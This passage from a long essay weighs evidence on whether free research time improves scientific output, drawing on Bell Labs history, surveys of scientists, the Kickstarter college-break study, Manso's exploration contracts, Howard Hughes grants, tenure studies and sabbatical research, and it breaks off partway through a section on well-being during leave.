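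Pierce made good use of his own freedom as a senior engineer. He was a science fiction enthusiast, and in 1954 the Princeton section of a professional society asked him to talk about space. For the talk, he calculated how well a satellite could relay radio signals between distant points on Earth. He published it the next year but did little more with the idea until the first satellites went up in 1957 and 1958. Then he and his colleague Rudolf Kompfner tried to get a large metal-coated balloon into orbit to reflect signals.

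Kelly, then president of Bell Labs, was unimpressed by the idea. Support was easier to get after he retired in 1959 and Fisk succeeded him. In August 1960, NASA launched the balloon, called Echo, and it carried a voice signal from one coast of the United States to the other. AT&T, Bell's parent company, then built Telstar, a satellite that could amplify signals, but in 1962 Congress gave international satellite communication to a new company. By then the Bell companies had spent $50 million on satellites.

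The first calculations needed only time and a good knowledge of radio. Everything after that needed money and permission, as the Post-it Note did at 3M, and Pierce might have got neither if Kelly had stayed a few years longer. The returns are hard to add up, because AT&T lost the business it had hoped for, but Penzias and Wilson made their prizewinning measurements with the antenna Bell had built for Echo.

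Pierce said good researchers faced few questions about their work. In his experience, Bell encouraged work that was either very good or very useful, and the more inspired it was, the less useful it had to be in the short run. He also quoted David Slepian, a Bell mathematician, who thought research should be "random in the small, but not in the large". Slepian meant that nobody should dictate a scientist's next step, but that it helps if the people nearby are working in the same general area.

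### How much freedom the transistor needed

The work on the transistor fits Slepian's rule well. A transistor amplifies electrical signals, as vacuum tubes did, but it is smaller and uses much less power. It is made from a semiconductor, such as germanium or silicon, which conducts electricity less well than a metal.

Management chose the research area. In the summer of 1945, Shockley convinced Kelly, then director of research, that Bell should group its specialists in solid-state physics in one department. The new group had about half a million dollars a year, enough for 20 to 30 scientists, and probably fewer than half of them worked on semiconductors. The project's purpose, according to early reports, was to advance knowledge of these materials. Shockley badly wanted to build an amplifier, but several others in the group had little interest in devices.

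Shockley's first design used an electric field outside the semiconductor to change the number of electrons free to carry current inside it. Experiments in 1946 and 1947 produced roughly a thousandth of the predicted effect, and sometimes an effect in the wrong direction. John Bardeen suggested that the field was acting on electrons trapped at the surface. He and Walter Brattain began a series of experiments to test this. In one, they placed two metal contacts close together on a germanium crystal and found that switching on a current through one contact increased the current through the other. The device amplified, though they had not set up that experiment hoping it would.

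To explain the result, the group had to think about "minority carriers", the scarcer of the two kinds of electric charge that move through a semiconductor. Physicists knew about minority carriers but had mostly ignored them. Once Shockley saw that they mattered, he designed a better transistor on paper, and by 1951 Bell had a reliable version.

No manager could have assigned the decisive experiment, because nobody knew beforehand that it would be decisive. Nelson generalizes from this, arguing that scientists often sense which line of work is promising long before they can defend it in words, so a research director who asks for reasons gets poor ones and chooses worse than the scientist would have. In Nelson's view, freedom leads to better decisions and also lets scientists move quickly to whatever has begun to look exciting.

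Nelson attaches two conditions to research freedom. The scientists' incentives must roughly match the organization's goals, and each scientist must be able to choose well without knowing what a large number of other people are doing. The second condition fails in a project with many interlocking parts, where the manager at the centre has better information than the individual scientists. Nelson adds that open-ended research suits a company with a wide range of products, because it can probably use whatever turns up, while a firm with a narrow range has much less reason to expect that.

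The development of the transistor is good evidence for letting researchers decide their next step, but much weaker evidence for letting them choose any field. Bell also limited this freedom by discouraging researchers from developing a device beyond a simple working model. In 1948 it set up a separate group to turn the transistor into a product, and by 1950 more people worked on that than on the research.

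Nelson was cautious about generalizing from one case, and admitted to having found few specific examples of the informal help among colleagues that seemed so important to the result. Nelson also chose the case because it had succeeded, so the study is open to survivorship bias.

### Claude Shannon before and after

Before he became famous for founding information theory, Claude Shannon worked on secret codes, the aiming of anti-aircraft guns, and the mathematics of carrying telephone calls more efficiently, and the applied staff often came to him for advice. He is the usual example of what a genius does when left alone, but Gilliam points out that most of the stories of him juggling, building chess machines and riding a unicycle down the corridors date from after he became famous.

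Afterwards Bell let Shannon do as he pleased, even work with his office door closed. Gilliam thought he achieved little or nothing with this freedom compared with his earlier years. Shannon seems to have felt uneasy about it. When he left for MIT in 1956, he wrote to his supervisor that his freedom at Bell had always seemed "something of a special favor".

Gilliam's verdict is a little harsh. In 1950 Shannon published one of the first papers on how to program a computer to play chess, and later programmers built on it. It is also unfair to compare his work before and after Bell gave him full freedom, because the freedom was a reward for information theory, one of the great results of the century, and almost anything he did next would have looked small beside it. His career can't show that freedom made him less productive. But it doesn't support the case for complete freedom either, though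 people often cite it that way, because he produced information theory while doing ordinary work for Bell.

### Other reasons for Bell's success

Bell's researchers had several advantages besides freedom, and the most obvious was money. AT&T's near-monopoly of American telephone service gave the laboratories a dependable income. Pierce remembered that all the money came from one place and followed whatever people were working on, which made it easy to drop a failing project, whereas each university professor was tied to an outside agency. Nelson doubted that a small company could have paid for two years of semiconductor research with no promise of a product. AT&T could also use improvements throughout its national network, and so recover research costs that would have ruined a smaller firm.

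Shockley's group also built on radar work from the Second World War, which had taught scientists at Bell and at Purdue University how to make very pure germanium and silicon and how to add impurities in exact amounts. Pierce remembered the war as a time of very long hours, when everyone agreed on what the problems were. He had been nearly lost with a free choice of subject in 1936, but a few years later he was helping to design tubes used in all American microwave radar receivers.

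Bell also had exceptional people. It hired Pierce and Shockley during the Depression, when new engineering PhDs were glad to get any job. After the war it continued to attract outstanding scientists, although Nelson says its salaries were not particularly high for industry. They came because they could publish, keep up with university colleagues and choose their own problems. Talent and freedom are only partly rival explanations, because freedom helped attract the talent. If freedom mainly helped Bell recruit, the benefit would shrink as other employers offered it too.

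Gilliam prefers good management as the explanation, and considers the systems engineers central to it. Nelson gives more weight to hiring and to housing researchers in the same building as the engineers who would use their results.

Bell's history alone can't show which of these mattered most, because Bell had all of them during the same decades. A fair comparison would need a laboratory with a monopoly's income and tightly assigned work, or one with Bell's freedom and an ordinary budget. The closest example in Nelson's account is the group at Purdue, which had a university's freedom but no telephone company's support. Nelson thought its work might have led to the transistor, which suggests the physics was ready to be discovered. Bell got there first, but it had so many advantages over Purdue that its success doesn't show which one mattered most.

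### What surveys found about autonomy

The best-known survey comparing scientists with different amounts of freedom is *Scientists in Organizations* (1966) by Donald Pelz and Frank Andrews of the University of Michigan. They questioned 1,311 scientists and engineers in 11 industrial, government and university organizations about how much influence they had over the goals of their own work, and how much their supervisors, colleagues and clients had. They measured performance by asking senior people and colleagues to judge each scientist's contribution to the field and usefulness to the organization, and by counting papers, patents and internal reports from the previous five years.

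Scientists with a strong voice in their own goals generally performed better than those with a weak one. But among those with doctorates, people who decided almost everything alone did less well than those who shared the decision with others. Autonomy was associated with good performance in moderately coordinated departments, but in the most loosely run departments, the most autonomous scientists were relatively ineffective. Pelz and Andrews thought these scientists had plenty of security but too little challenge, which is close to what Pierce said about himself in 1936.

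They also found that scientists with doctorates performed best when they spent about three-quarters of their time on technical work and the rest on teaching or administration. Those who did only research performed somewhat worse. Contact with students and administrators may supply new problems. Good work may also lead to the other duties, because organizations ask their best scientists to teach, advise and sit on committees. The survey therefore doesn't show that taking on these duties would improve an average researcher's work.

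A much smaller study, *Autonomy, Gratification and R & D Outputs* (1974), found less benefit from autonomy. It compared 32 scientists, each working alone on a project with high or low autonomy. Those doing development work were more satisfied and got on better with others when they had high autonomy, but those doing research showed no difference in attitudes or behaviour. With so few people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, but the result for researchers is still notable because advocates of free time expect them to benefit most.

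### Does good work lead to freedom?

Selection may distort these surveys, as it does comparisons with IBM's Fellows, because a manager who trusts a successful scientist will probably ask fewer questions. *Effects of Performance on Leadership, Cohesiveness, Influence, Satisfaction, and Subsequent Performance* (Farris and Lim, 1968) reports an experiment that tested this possibility.

Farris and Lim divided 200 management students at MIT into 50 groups of four. One student in each group played a foreman and the others played workers who assembled fuel pumps. The foreman had to discuss a change in working methods with the workers for 20 minutes. They told 20 randomly chosen foremen that their group was among the ten most productive of 50 in the company, and told another 20 that theirs was among the ten least productive. The remaining ten foremen and all the workers received no such information.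 Afterwards the workers rated their foreman on seven-point scales.

| Workers' rating of the foreman | Foreman believed the group was productive | Foreman believed it was unproductive |
|---|---|---|
| Allows freedom and autonomy in the work | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Has trust and confidence in the workers | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Gives recognition for a job well done | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Exerts unreasonable pressure | 2.8 | 3.5 |
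| Is punitive or critical | 1.8 | 3.6 |

The groups did not really differ in past performance, so the foremen's beliefs about it must have caused these differences, including the greater freedom they gave the "productive" groups. The freer groups did not come up with better answers. Seven of the 20 "productive" groups found the most inventive solution, compared with ten of the 20 "unproductive" ones, a gap that could be due to chance.

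Students playing foremen for 20 minutes are very different from research directors, and the effect on freedom was less than a point on the scale. But Farris had found the same pattern in a study that followed people at work over time, where several features of their managers' leadership were more strongly related to earlier performance than to later performance. Freedom may still affect research, and Farris and Lim themselves thought that leadership and performance probably influence each other. But a survey taken at a single moment, like the one by Pelz and Andrews, may considerably overstate what an organization would gain by giving more freedom to people who have not yet earned it. Bell's treatment of Shannon is an extreme case of freedom following performance.

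### Time pressure

In *Time Pressure and Performance of Scientists and Engineers* (1972), Andrews and Farris followed scientists and engineers for five years and found that those who felt more time pressure at the start went on to do more useful and innovative work, and more of it. The relationship held after Andrews and Farris allowed for education, seniority and whether the person was a supervisor. The finding is relevant to free time because free time is supposed to help partly by relieving pressure.

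The researchers measured people more than once, so they could also check whether good scientists feel more pressed because they attract more work. Earlier performance predicted later pressure poorly. This makes it more likely that pressure helped, but ambition could still explain both the pressure and the performance. The better scientists also wanted more pressure, and someone eager to finish an exciting project will feel short of time even if no manager sets a deadline.

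Teresa Amabile, Constance Hadley and Steven Kramer reported in *Creativity Under the Gun* (2002) that people were 45% less likely to think creatively on days when they rated their time pressure seven out of seven than on other days. The effect lasted for another day or two. The researchers collected more than 9,000 daily diary entries from 177 people on 22 project teams at seven American companies. Each day, participants rated their time pressure and described an event at work, and the researchers searched these descriptions for signs of creative thinking.

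The two studies measured different things. Andrews and Farris compared people over years, and a scientist who is generally busy may still have many calm days. The diaries tracked people day by day, which makes ambition a less likely explanation, since a person's ambition changes little from one day to the next. But a diary entry reporting an idea doesn't show whether the idea was any good, and an emergency that fills a day with meetings leaves little time for ideas, whether or not the deadline is tight.

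Some exceptions in the diaries may reconcile the results. Some people thought creatively under great pressure, usually when they believed the work was urgent for a good reason and could concentrate on one problem for most of the day. The less creative days tended to be full of interruptions and unrelated demands. Without deadlines, some people coasted unless something encouraged them to explore. Pierce's wartime work on radar had both urgency and a single clear purpose. Research organizations may therefore get more ideas by keeping meetings and small requests out of researchers' exploration time than by removing every deadline.

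## Experiments and natural experiments on free time, secure jobs and long grants

The surveys did not establish whether freedom leads to good work or follows from it. Several economists have therefore studied cases in which a manager's opinion did not determine who was free and when. These cases involve college calendars, a laboratory game, a charity's choice of scientists and the award of tenure, and they differ a great deal in how well they rule out selection.

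### Free time during college breaks

In *Slack Time and Innovation* (2018), Agrawal, Catalini and colleagues studied what people make when their ordinary work stops for a week or more. They compared the calendars of 200 leading American colleges with 165,410 projects on Kickstarter, a website where people ask the public for money to produce gadgets, films, games and other creative work. Backers get their money back if a project misses its funding target.

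The researchers counted the projects posted each week in 10,091 American cities from April 2009 to April 2015. They treated a city as on break if one of the 200 colleges was within five miles of its centre and on break that week. Cities on break averaged 0.40 new projects a week, against 0.04 in all other city-weeks, but most of this gap exists because people in cities with colleges post more projects all year round. The researchers therefore compared each city with itself in other weeks and removed nationwide changes in each week. This works because colleges take their breaks at different times.

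After these adjustments, a break added 0.024 projects per city per week. The average over all cities and weeks was 0.052, so the published paper describes the increase as 45%. That average includes thousands of towns with no leading college nearby, where people post very little. The increase is only about 6% of the 0.40 projects that cities on break produced. It amounts to 458 extra projects a year across the United States, and these colleges enrol more than four million students.

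The increase seems to come from the free time. When top engineering schools were on break, people posted more technology projects but no more art projects, and the reverse was true of art and design schools. Postings also rose when heavy snow unexpectedly closed a college. They did not dip in the weeks before a break, as they would have if students had been saving up projects for the holidays. Projects posted just before a break raised no more than usual once it began, which suggests that students were not spending the break browsing the site and giving money.

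Agrawal and colleagues expected breaks to produce more very good projects and more very bad ones, and they used a simple model to explain why. A project's value is the quality of the idea multiplied by the effort put into it, and students give up less for each hour of effort during a break because they have no coursework to miss. Suppose they give up half as much. A student with a strong idea, with a quality of 8, puts in 4 units of effort during term, for a value of 32. During a break, the student puts in 8 units, for a value of 64. Preparing a Kickstarter page takes at least 3 units of effort in this example. During term, that is too much for a weak idea with a quality of 2, so the student drops it. During a break, the idea is just worth pursuing, and it becomes a poor project with a value of 6.

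To test this, the researchers sorted projects into 15 groups by the amount of money they raised.

| Projects grouped by money raised | Change during breaks, per 1,000 city-weeks |
|---|---|
| Lowest group | +9.1 |
| Second-lowest group | −11.5 |
| Groups 3 to 6 | −5.8 |
| Groups 7 to 15 (highest) | +31.4 |

The gains in the upper groups are fairly convincing and grow steadily towards the top. The evidence for more bad projects is weaker than the paper's summary suggests, because the second-lowest group lost more projects than the lowest one gained. If the researchers had merged the two, they would have found a slight fall. Money raised also measures popularity with backers, who may overlook a good project or pay for a bad one.

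Projects from break weeks drew on a wider range of skills. Complex projects from those weeks were more likely to be done by teams, while simple ones showed no significant change. Agrawal and colleagues argue that people with different skills can work together only when they are free at the same time, which is hard to arrange during term. Atlassian's developers had a similar difficulty when they tried to take their 20% time separately. The researchers conclude that long, unbroken blocks matter most for ambitious projects, but they had no comparison group of students with the same number of free hours scattered across the term. Breaks gave people more hours, fewer interruptions and a fixed end date together, and any of these could have helped.

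In an earlier version of the study, Agrawal, Catalini and Goldfarb (2015) inferred that many students already had an idea and used the break for dull remaining tasks, such as making the video and filling in the forms. Postings rose most early in a break, too soon for someone to have thought of an idea and developed it from nothing. Breaks also did not especially favour projects with short development times. The snow closures fit this explanation, since a day or two off is enough to finish a project page but seldom enough to invent a product.

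Kickstarter also in effect tested screening. In May 2012, after several well-funded projects had delivered late or not at all, it began to require a working prototype for design and technology projects and a manufacturing plan for hardware. The share of projects seeking more than $30,000 during breaks then rose in those two categories relative to the others, as did the use of teams. Such requirements probably discourage weak projects more than strong ones. A research organization would have trouble copying them, because a researcher who already had a working prototype would have little need for time to find out whether the idea was good.

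Posting a project on Kickstarter resembles the last stage of product development much more than the first months of research. Backers decide within weeks, while other scientists may take years to recognize a useful result. Agrawal and colleagues also say they could not tell whether the break projects were more exploratory than the rest. The biggest difference for an employer is that its researchers would have to give up assigned work for such projects, whereas the colleges had no classes during breaks.

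### Why early failure and later success need different treatment

A student whose project fails loses little except time, but an employee with nothing to show after a year may lose a promotion or a job, because a manager often can't tell whether the employee tried something difficult or did nothing. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) uses a mathematical model to work out how an employer should pay someone whose task is likely to fail at first.

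The model begins with a person working alone for two periods. The conventional method succeeds with a known probability *p*. A new method has a lower expected chance of success on the first try, *q*, but if it succeeds, its expected chance on the next try rises to *r*, which is higher than *p*. A person who tries the new method can keep it if it works and return to the conventional one if it doesn't. Trying the new method first therefore gives *q* + *qr* + (1 − *q*)*p* expected successes over the two periods, compared with 2*p* for using the conventional method in both.

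Suppose the old method works half the time, and the new one either always works or never does, with a 40% chance that it always works. Over two periods, sticking with the old method gives one expected success. Trying the new one gives 0.4 in the first period and 0.7 in the second, for a total of 1.1. Exploring is better even though it is more likely to fail at first, because the person learns which method to use in the second period.

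Manso notes that exploration is worth a larger early sacrifice when more periods remain, because there is more time to use what it reveals. In the example, the new method needs a better than 1-in-2 chance of working with one period left, but a 1-in-3 chance is enough with two periods left, and 1 in 10 is enough with nine. The required chance also falls when colleagues can copy a discovery. If one of 20 researchers tries the method in the first period and all 20 can use it in the second, it needs only a 1-in-22 chance. These figures overstate the case for exploration because they assume that a single try shows whether the method works, which is rarely true in research.

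Manso then adds an employer, who can see whether the work succeeded but not which method the employee used. A bonus for success in the first period would discourage exploration, because the old method is more likely to earn it. Success in the second period is better evidence of exploration, since someone who has explored knows more by then. The best contract therefore tolerates early failure and pays well for later success. Under it, an employee who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. In some cases the employer should even reward early failure.

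The employer also has to commit to these terms in advance and give the employee timely feedback on performance. In the model, the threat of dismissal discourages idleness but also pushes people back to the conventional method, so whether it helps depends on which problem is worse.

In this model, researchers need more than protected hours. A company that reserves a day a week but bases promotions on the year's assigned work still rewards early success. Some Google employees complained about this. At the other extreme, an organization that never asks what came of the time removes the penalty for failure but adds no reward for success.

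### The lemonade-stand experiment

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013), Ederer and Manso tested the model on volunteers at a Harvard laboratory. Each volunteer ran a computerized lemonade stand for 20 periods and chose its location, price and recipe in every period, from more than six million possible combinations. Volunteers received a letter from the "previous manager", who recommended a strategy that worked fairly well in the business district and mentioned never having tried another location. The most profitable strategy was to sell a sweeter, cheaper, pink lemonade near the school, but a volunteer who moved there and kept the old recipe would do badly at first.

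The researchers split the volunteers into groups of about 50 that differed only in how they were paid. One group got a fixed wage, and another got half of its profits from all 20 periods. A third had what the researchers called an exploration contract, which paid nothing for the first ten periods and half of the profits from the last ten.

Two further groups had the exploration contract, but their game would stop after ten periods if their profits were too low. One of these groups would receive a consolation payment if that happened, like the "golden parachute" some executives get when they are dismissed.

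| Terms | Volunteers who ended in the best location |
|---|---|
| Exploration contract | 80% |
| Exploration contract, with a threat of early termination and a consolation payment | 65% |
| Fixed wage | 60% |
| Exploration contract, with a threat of early termination | 45% |
| Half of all profits | 40% |

Volunteers who earned a share of all their profits mostly adjusted the previous manager's recipe. In the first ten periods they chose a new location only 50% of the time, compared with 80% under the exploration contract. Those on a fixed wage explored a lot but carelessly. Only 55% kept full notes of what they tried and what it earned, compared with 82% of those on the exploration contract. Poor notes made it harder to learn from what they tried, so volunteers who were free to explore but had no stake in the result wasted some of their exploration.

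This is a true experiment, so it is good evidence that the terms caused the differences, but the setting is narrow. The sessions lasted about an hour and volunteers earned $24 on average, so nobody was risking a career. Ederer and Manso also designed the game so that a better strategy existed elsewhere, and hinted at this in the letter. The results show which contract makes people search, but not how often searching leads to something better in real research, where the existing approach may turn out to be the best one.

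The groups that faced early termination are the most relevant to exploration time. They had the same reward for later success as the plain exploration group, but the threat of termination cut the share who found the best location from 80% to 45%. A researcher on a one-year contract is in much the same position, no matter how many free days the employer offers.

### Howard Hughes investigators and ordinary grant holders

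*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) offers the closest comparison outside the laboratory. It compares biomedical scientists appointed as investigators by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similar scientists on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American government funder of medical research. The institute's appointments, then five years long, resemble Manso's exploration contract. The institute lets scientists change direction and is lenient about early failure, but it expects a strong record in the long run. The usual NIH grant pays for a project described in advance, comes up for renewal sooner, and is hard to renew after a failure.

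The institute chooses exceptional people, so average NIH scientists would make a poor comparison group. Azoulay and colleagues instead compared its investigators with winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who were plausible candidates for appointment. They used each scientist's record to estimate the probability of being appointed, and gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the investigators. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, so any constant difference in ability between the groups would cancel out.

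On their preferred estimates, an appointment raised a scientist's total number of papers by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. Investigators also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than the least-cited paper they had written before their appointment. The subjects of their work also changed in ways that suggested they were exploring new lines of research.

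Azoulay and colleagues treat the extra failures as evidence against selection. If the institute had merely picked people who were about to do their best work, those people should have failed less often. But the investigators published 39% more papers in total and had 35% more failures, so failures made up about the same share of their work as before. Their number of top papers nearly doubled, which is harder to explain by the rise in output.

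Selection remains the main worry, because the weights can account only for what appears in a scientist's record. The institute's reviewers also read proposals and talked to people in the field, and they may have noticed promising unpublished results. Scientists with such results would have improved after the appointment date even without the appointment. A lottery among the finalists could have ruled this out, but the institute did not hold one.

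Myers and Tham (2023) point out in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* that Howard Hughes funding is larger than an NIH grant, lasts longer and has fewer constraints, so it is difficult to say which of these made the difference. An organization that can offer only one of them may not get the same results.

### What professors do after tenure

Tenure gives professors a secure job with few conditions attached, usually after several years in which they must publish well or leave. A common argument for tenure is that people who can't be dismissed will attempt bolder work. Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep tested this in *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?* (2018), using academics who had worked in the top 50 American economics and finance departments between 1996 and 2014. Of the 2,763 people they found, 2,092 had received tenure. The main analysis covers 980 of them, whose work they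 could follow from five years before tenure to ten years after.

A paper counted as a "homerun" if it was among the 10% most cited in economics and finance for its year, and as a "bomb" if it was among the 10% least cited. In the first two years after tenure, the numbers of papers and homeruns each fell by about 30%. Over the next eight years, papers fell by a further 15% and homeruns by a further 35%, while bombs rose by 35%. A paper written around the time of tenure had about a 20% chance of being a homerun, compared with 15% ten years later.

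Some of the early fall would have happened without any change in behaviour, because universities tend to grant tenure just after a run of successes, and few people keep up such a run. The slower decline over the next eight years is harder to explain this way. Age alone doesn't explain it either, because people who got tenure after five years peaked at about that point, and people who got it after seven years peaked later. Economists who began their careers at the ten most prestigious universities showed the same pattern as the rest.

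Brogaard and colleagues conclude that economists take fewer risks once their jobs are secure. The economists had more papers at the bottom and fewer at the top. If they had been attempting harder problems and often failing, they should also have had more papers at the top, as the Howard Hughes investigators apparently did. To check whether bold papers simply take longer to win recognition, the researchers repeated the analysis with papers that had been out for at least ten years, and found the same falls of 15% and 35%.

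They found no sign that economists were more likely to work with new co-authors, publish in new journals or move to new subject areas after tenure. However, they counted only papers in 51 economics and finance journals, so an economist who began writing books or collaborating with epidemiologists would appear to have slowed down.

Tenured professors may also have less time for research. According to *The national survey of academic researchers*, professors' administrative duties often increase sharply after tenure, which can explain much of the fall in their research hours. Brogaard and colleagues doubt that such duties explain their results, because they would expect busy people to drop their weakest projects first, which would reduce the number of bombs. But a busy person might instead finish every project with less care. If so, the economists gained security but lost exploration time,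 and the study provides little evidence of what they would have done with both.

*Tenure and research trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of the question, followed 12,611 American academics in 15 disciplines who received tenure between 2012 and 2015, from five years before tenure to five years after. In every discipline, the number of papers rose steeply until about the time of tenure. It then fell in business, economics, mathematics, sociology and political science, but stayed high in the other ten disciplines, where most research happens in laboratories. Very few of the academics stopped publishing.

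Tripodi and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if it was in the top 5% for citations in its subfield and year. In nearly all fields, researchers generally published fewer hits after tenure, and hits made up a smaller share of their papers. They were also more likely to have written their most-cited paper before tenure than after. But their work became more novel, as measured by how unusual a combination of earlier work each paper cited, and their most novel paper of the 11 years studied tended to come after tenure.

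About two-thirds of the academics took up at least one new topic in the five years after tenure, and almost all of them kept at least one old topic. Researchers change topics without tenure too, so this alone doesn't show that tenure prompted the change. Among the roughly 5,000 people who started something new, post-tenure papers on new topics were more novel and more likely to be hits than post-tenure papers on old ones, but neither were as successful as their earlier work on the old topics. One plausible reason is that the old topics were running out. Staying with assigned or familiar work would not have preserved these people's former success rate.

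Brogaard and colleagues found no such move to new subjects, but they used much broader categories. An economist who switched from studying minimum wages to pensions might stay within labour economics and so not count as having changed area. Tripodi and colleagues grouped papers by shared references, which would probably put those two subjects in separate topics.

To see whether tenure mattered, Tripodi and colleagues compared professors with people from similar PhD programmes who had moved to Europe, joined government laboratories or not received tenure. These people's publication rates changed smoothly over time, without the sharp turn that professors showed at tenure. The evidence that tenure affects novelty is weaker. Novelty rose gradually over the 11 years, with no obvious break at tenure, so growing experience may explain the rise as well as job security does. The researchers call these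 results correlational.

### Why the Howard Hughes and tenure results differ

Howard Hughes investigators wrote many more top papers after their appointment, while tenured professors wrote fewer after tenure. Selection may explain part of this difference, since it probably biases the studies in opposite directions. If the institute's reviewers are good at spotting people who are about to succeed, the investigators will improve after the appointment anyway. A tenure committee looks mainly at what a person has already done, so it tends to grant tenure when that person's output is at a peak, and the following years look worse. Both the rise and the fall could therefore occur even if freedom had no effect.

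The terms were also different in ways that Manso's model treats as important.

| Arrangement | Is early failure safe? | Does later success bring a reward? | Did money come with it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College break | Yes | Yes, if backers pay | Only from backers | More projects, mostly successful ones |
| Exploration contract in the laboratory | Yes | Yes | No | More searching and better results |
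| Howard Hughes appointment | Mostly | Yes, at the renewal review | Yes, a great deal | More top papers and more failures |
| Tenure | Yes | Less than before | Not automatically | More novel papers but fewer hits |

A Howard Hughes investigator faces a review at the end of each term and can lose the funding, whereas a tenured professor keeps the job either way. Tenure removes the largest reward for success, but professors still compete for grants, prizes and further promotion. These remaining rewards may explain why output held up in laboratory sciences and fell in economics and mathematics. A biologist needs steady grants to pay students and buy equipment, so good results still matter a great deal after tenure, while a mathematician can carry on with almost no funding.

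Another possible explanation is that students and junior researchers in a laboratory keep producing papers when the professor slows down. But Tripodi and colleagues found that output in these fields also held up when they counted only papers on which the professor was a lead author. The number of hits generally fell in laboratory fields too, even though the number of papers did not. Competition for grants seems to keep professors productive, but it may not lead them to take more risks in their research.

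Money could account for much of the remaining difference. A new line of research in biology may need an instrument or two more people, and a scientist with free time but no budget can't pay for either. Howard Hughes investigators received both time and money, and nobody in these studies received only one of them from the institute, so the studies can't show how much each contributed.

### Hypothetical grants of different lengths

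Myers and Tham tried to separate the effect of a grant's length from the effect of its size. They surveyed professors at the 150 American universities with the most research funding, and offered each professor a hypothetical grant of random size and length that could be spent on any project. They then asked how the grant would change the professor's work, for example by making it riskier, faster or less closely related to what they were already doing.

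Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks only if they already had tenure. Untenured professors said they would slow down, as tenured professors did, but would not choose riskier projects. This fits the results of the lemonade experiment, in which the threat of termination undid most of the benefit of a good contract. Someone whose job depends on a decision in three years will want safe results by then, even with funding for six. These findings suggest that exploration time may produce cautious projects in an organization whose researchers are mostly young and on short contracts, unless the contracts change too.

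The effects were small even for tenured professors. Changing a grant's size or length by 15% to 30%, about the most a funder could realistically do, altered the chance that a professor would choose a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Professors were more inclined to expand their existing projects when grants were larger, and to try something less related to their current work when grants were smaller. This counts against the idea that Howard Hughes investigators explored because they were well funded, although the survey covered a much wider range of researchers and concerned a single grant of at most $2 million.

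These answers concern hypothetical grants, and people may not know how they would behave with a real one. Myers and Tham would have preferred a field experiment, but the typical grant at these universities is $300,000 over three years, so funding enough of them would be extremely expensive. Funders also rarely offer unusual terms that researchers could study instead, and grants of more than six years are very uncommon.

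In another part of the survey, professors were willing to give up about $50,000, on average, to make a grant one year longer. They valued a 1% increase in a grant's size nearly four times as much as a 1% increase in its length, which suggests that few of them saw the length of a single grant as their main obstacle. Many expected to find other funding when a grant ran out.

Professors who were comfortable with risk, or who could easily raise money elsewhere, cared most about the size of a grant, while cautious professors put relatively more value on its length. Myers and Tham think that a grant's terms may matter more for who applies than for what the winners do. A funder that offers smaller, longer grants in the hope of getting bolder research may therefore attract more cautious applicants.

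## Studies of sabbaticals and released time

A sabbatical is the longest stretch of free time most researchers ever get from an employer. Universities have granted sabbaticals for about 150 years, but few studies have examined the results. Ioppolo and Wooding (2023), in *How academic sabbaticals are used and how they contribute to research*, screened 194 articles on sabbaticals and found only three empirical studies from the previous ten years. Much of the rest was advice or personal reflection.

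### How the sabbatical became a project

Until the end of the nineteenth century, scholars who wanted time for research generally needed a private income. According to Social Science Space's *What's happened to sabbatical leave for academics* (2011), the University of Sydney began giving its professors leave in the 1860s. Many American universities followed after Harvard introduced paid research leave in 1880, and Oxford and Cambridge also offered leave by the 1920s. In Britain, the early leaves paid for travel, such as trips to watch an astronomical event or examine an ancient site.

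Universities later came to expect more in return for sabbaticals. Macfarlane (2022), in *The academic sabbatical as a symbol of change in higher education*, uses decades of university records from Australia and Britain to describe a shift from rest and academic travel to "hyper-productivity". In Times Higher Education's *Sabbaticals* (2022), Macfarlane calls the modern version a "frenzied burst of productive scholarship" aimed at grants and publications. Vassar College made the change early, replacing its sabbaticals with fellowships because the old system had done little for the college's own interests (*Sabbatical changes*, 1936). An elected committee picked the strongest applications, and one of the first fellowships went to an English lecturer who wanted to continue her research.

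Many universities now screen applications in a similar way. UCLA asks for the history of the project, and Grand Valley State University's *Guide to Completing the Proposal* tells applicants to show the preparation they have already done. Penn State's *Sabbatical Leave* asks what results to expect. Mount Royal University's *Sabbatical Leave Guidelines June 2023* (2023) favour "specific, obtainable goals" and call for reasonable assurance that the applicant can finish within the leave. Saint Louis University's examples of acceptable plans include full-time research on a clearly defined topic and writing a book or paper that already has an outline.

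Professors who meet these conditions choose their own question before the leave begins. The leave is then planned work, with little opportunity to find out that the question was a poor one. They do any exploration for the proposal earlier, between classes or in the evenings. The universities' caution is understandable, since they are paying professors who aren't teaching. The University of Illinois' *Communication #19* even provides for recovering the salary from a professor's new employer if the professor leaves within a year of coming back.

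Other universities review sabbatical plans less closely. At Cambridge, the head of department and the faculty board must approve a sabbatical, but Ioppolo and Wooding found that they generally do not assess the plans. Under Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *Research Leaves of Absence*, tenured professors get one paid semester of leave for every six they spend teaching. The faculty can also award an extra term to up to ten professors a year who have done an extraordinary amount of work other than research. This extra leave is more a reward for past work than an investment in new ideas. Studies that treat sabbaticals as a single practice therefore combine leaves that differ greatly in how much exploration they allow.

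### Well-being before, during and after leave

The best-controlled study of sabbaticals is about how professors felt. Davidson, Eden and colleagues (2010), in *Sabbatical Leave*, followed faculty from ten universities in Israel, New Zealand and the United States who went on leave between 2000 and 2002. They matched each one with a colleague of the same department, rank, seniority and sex who was not on leave that year. Both members of a pair filled in questionnaires about a month before the end of the semester preceding the leave, midway through the leave, and midway through the first semester after it.

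The questionnaires covered nine sources of stress in academic work, such as having too little time to keep up with the field, and five signs of emotional exhaustion, which the researchers used to measure burnout. The questionnaires also covered positive feelings, such as enthusiasm, and satisfaction with life. The table gives the average scores for the 129 pairs in which both people responded every time, though a few answers are missing.

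| Measure | On leave: before | During | After | Not on leave: before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 2.78 | 1.90 | 2.60 | 2.75 | 2.76 | 2.82 |
| Burnout | 2.36 | 1.28 | 2.17 | 2.30 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
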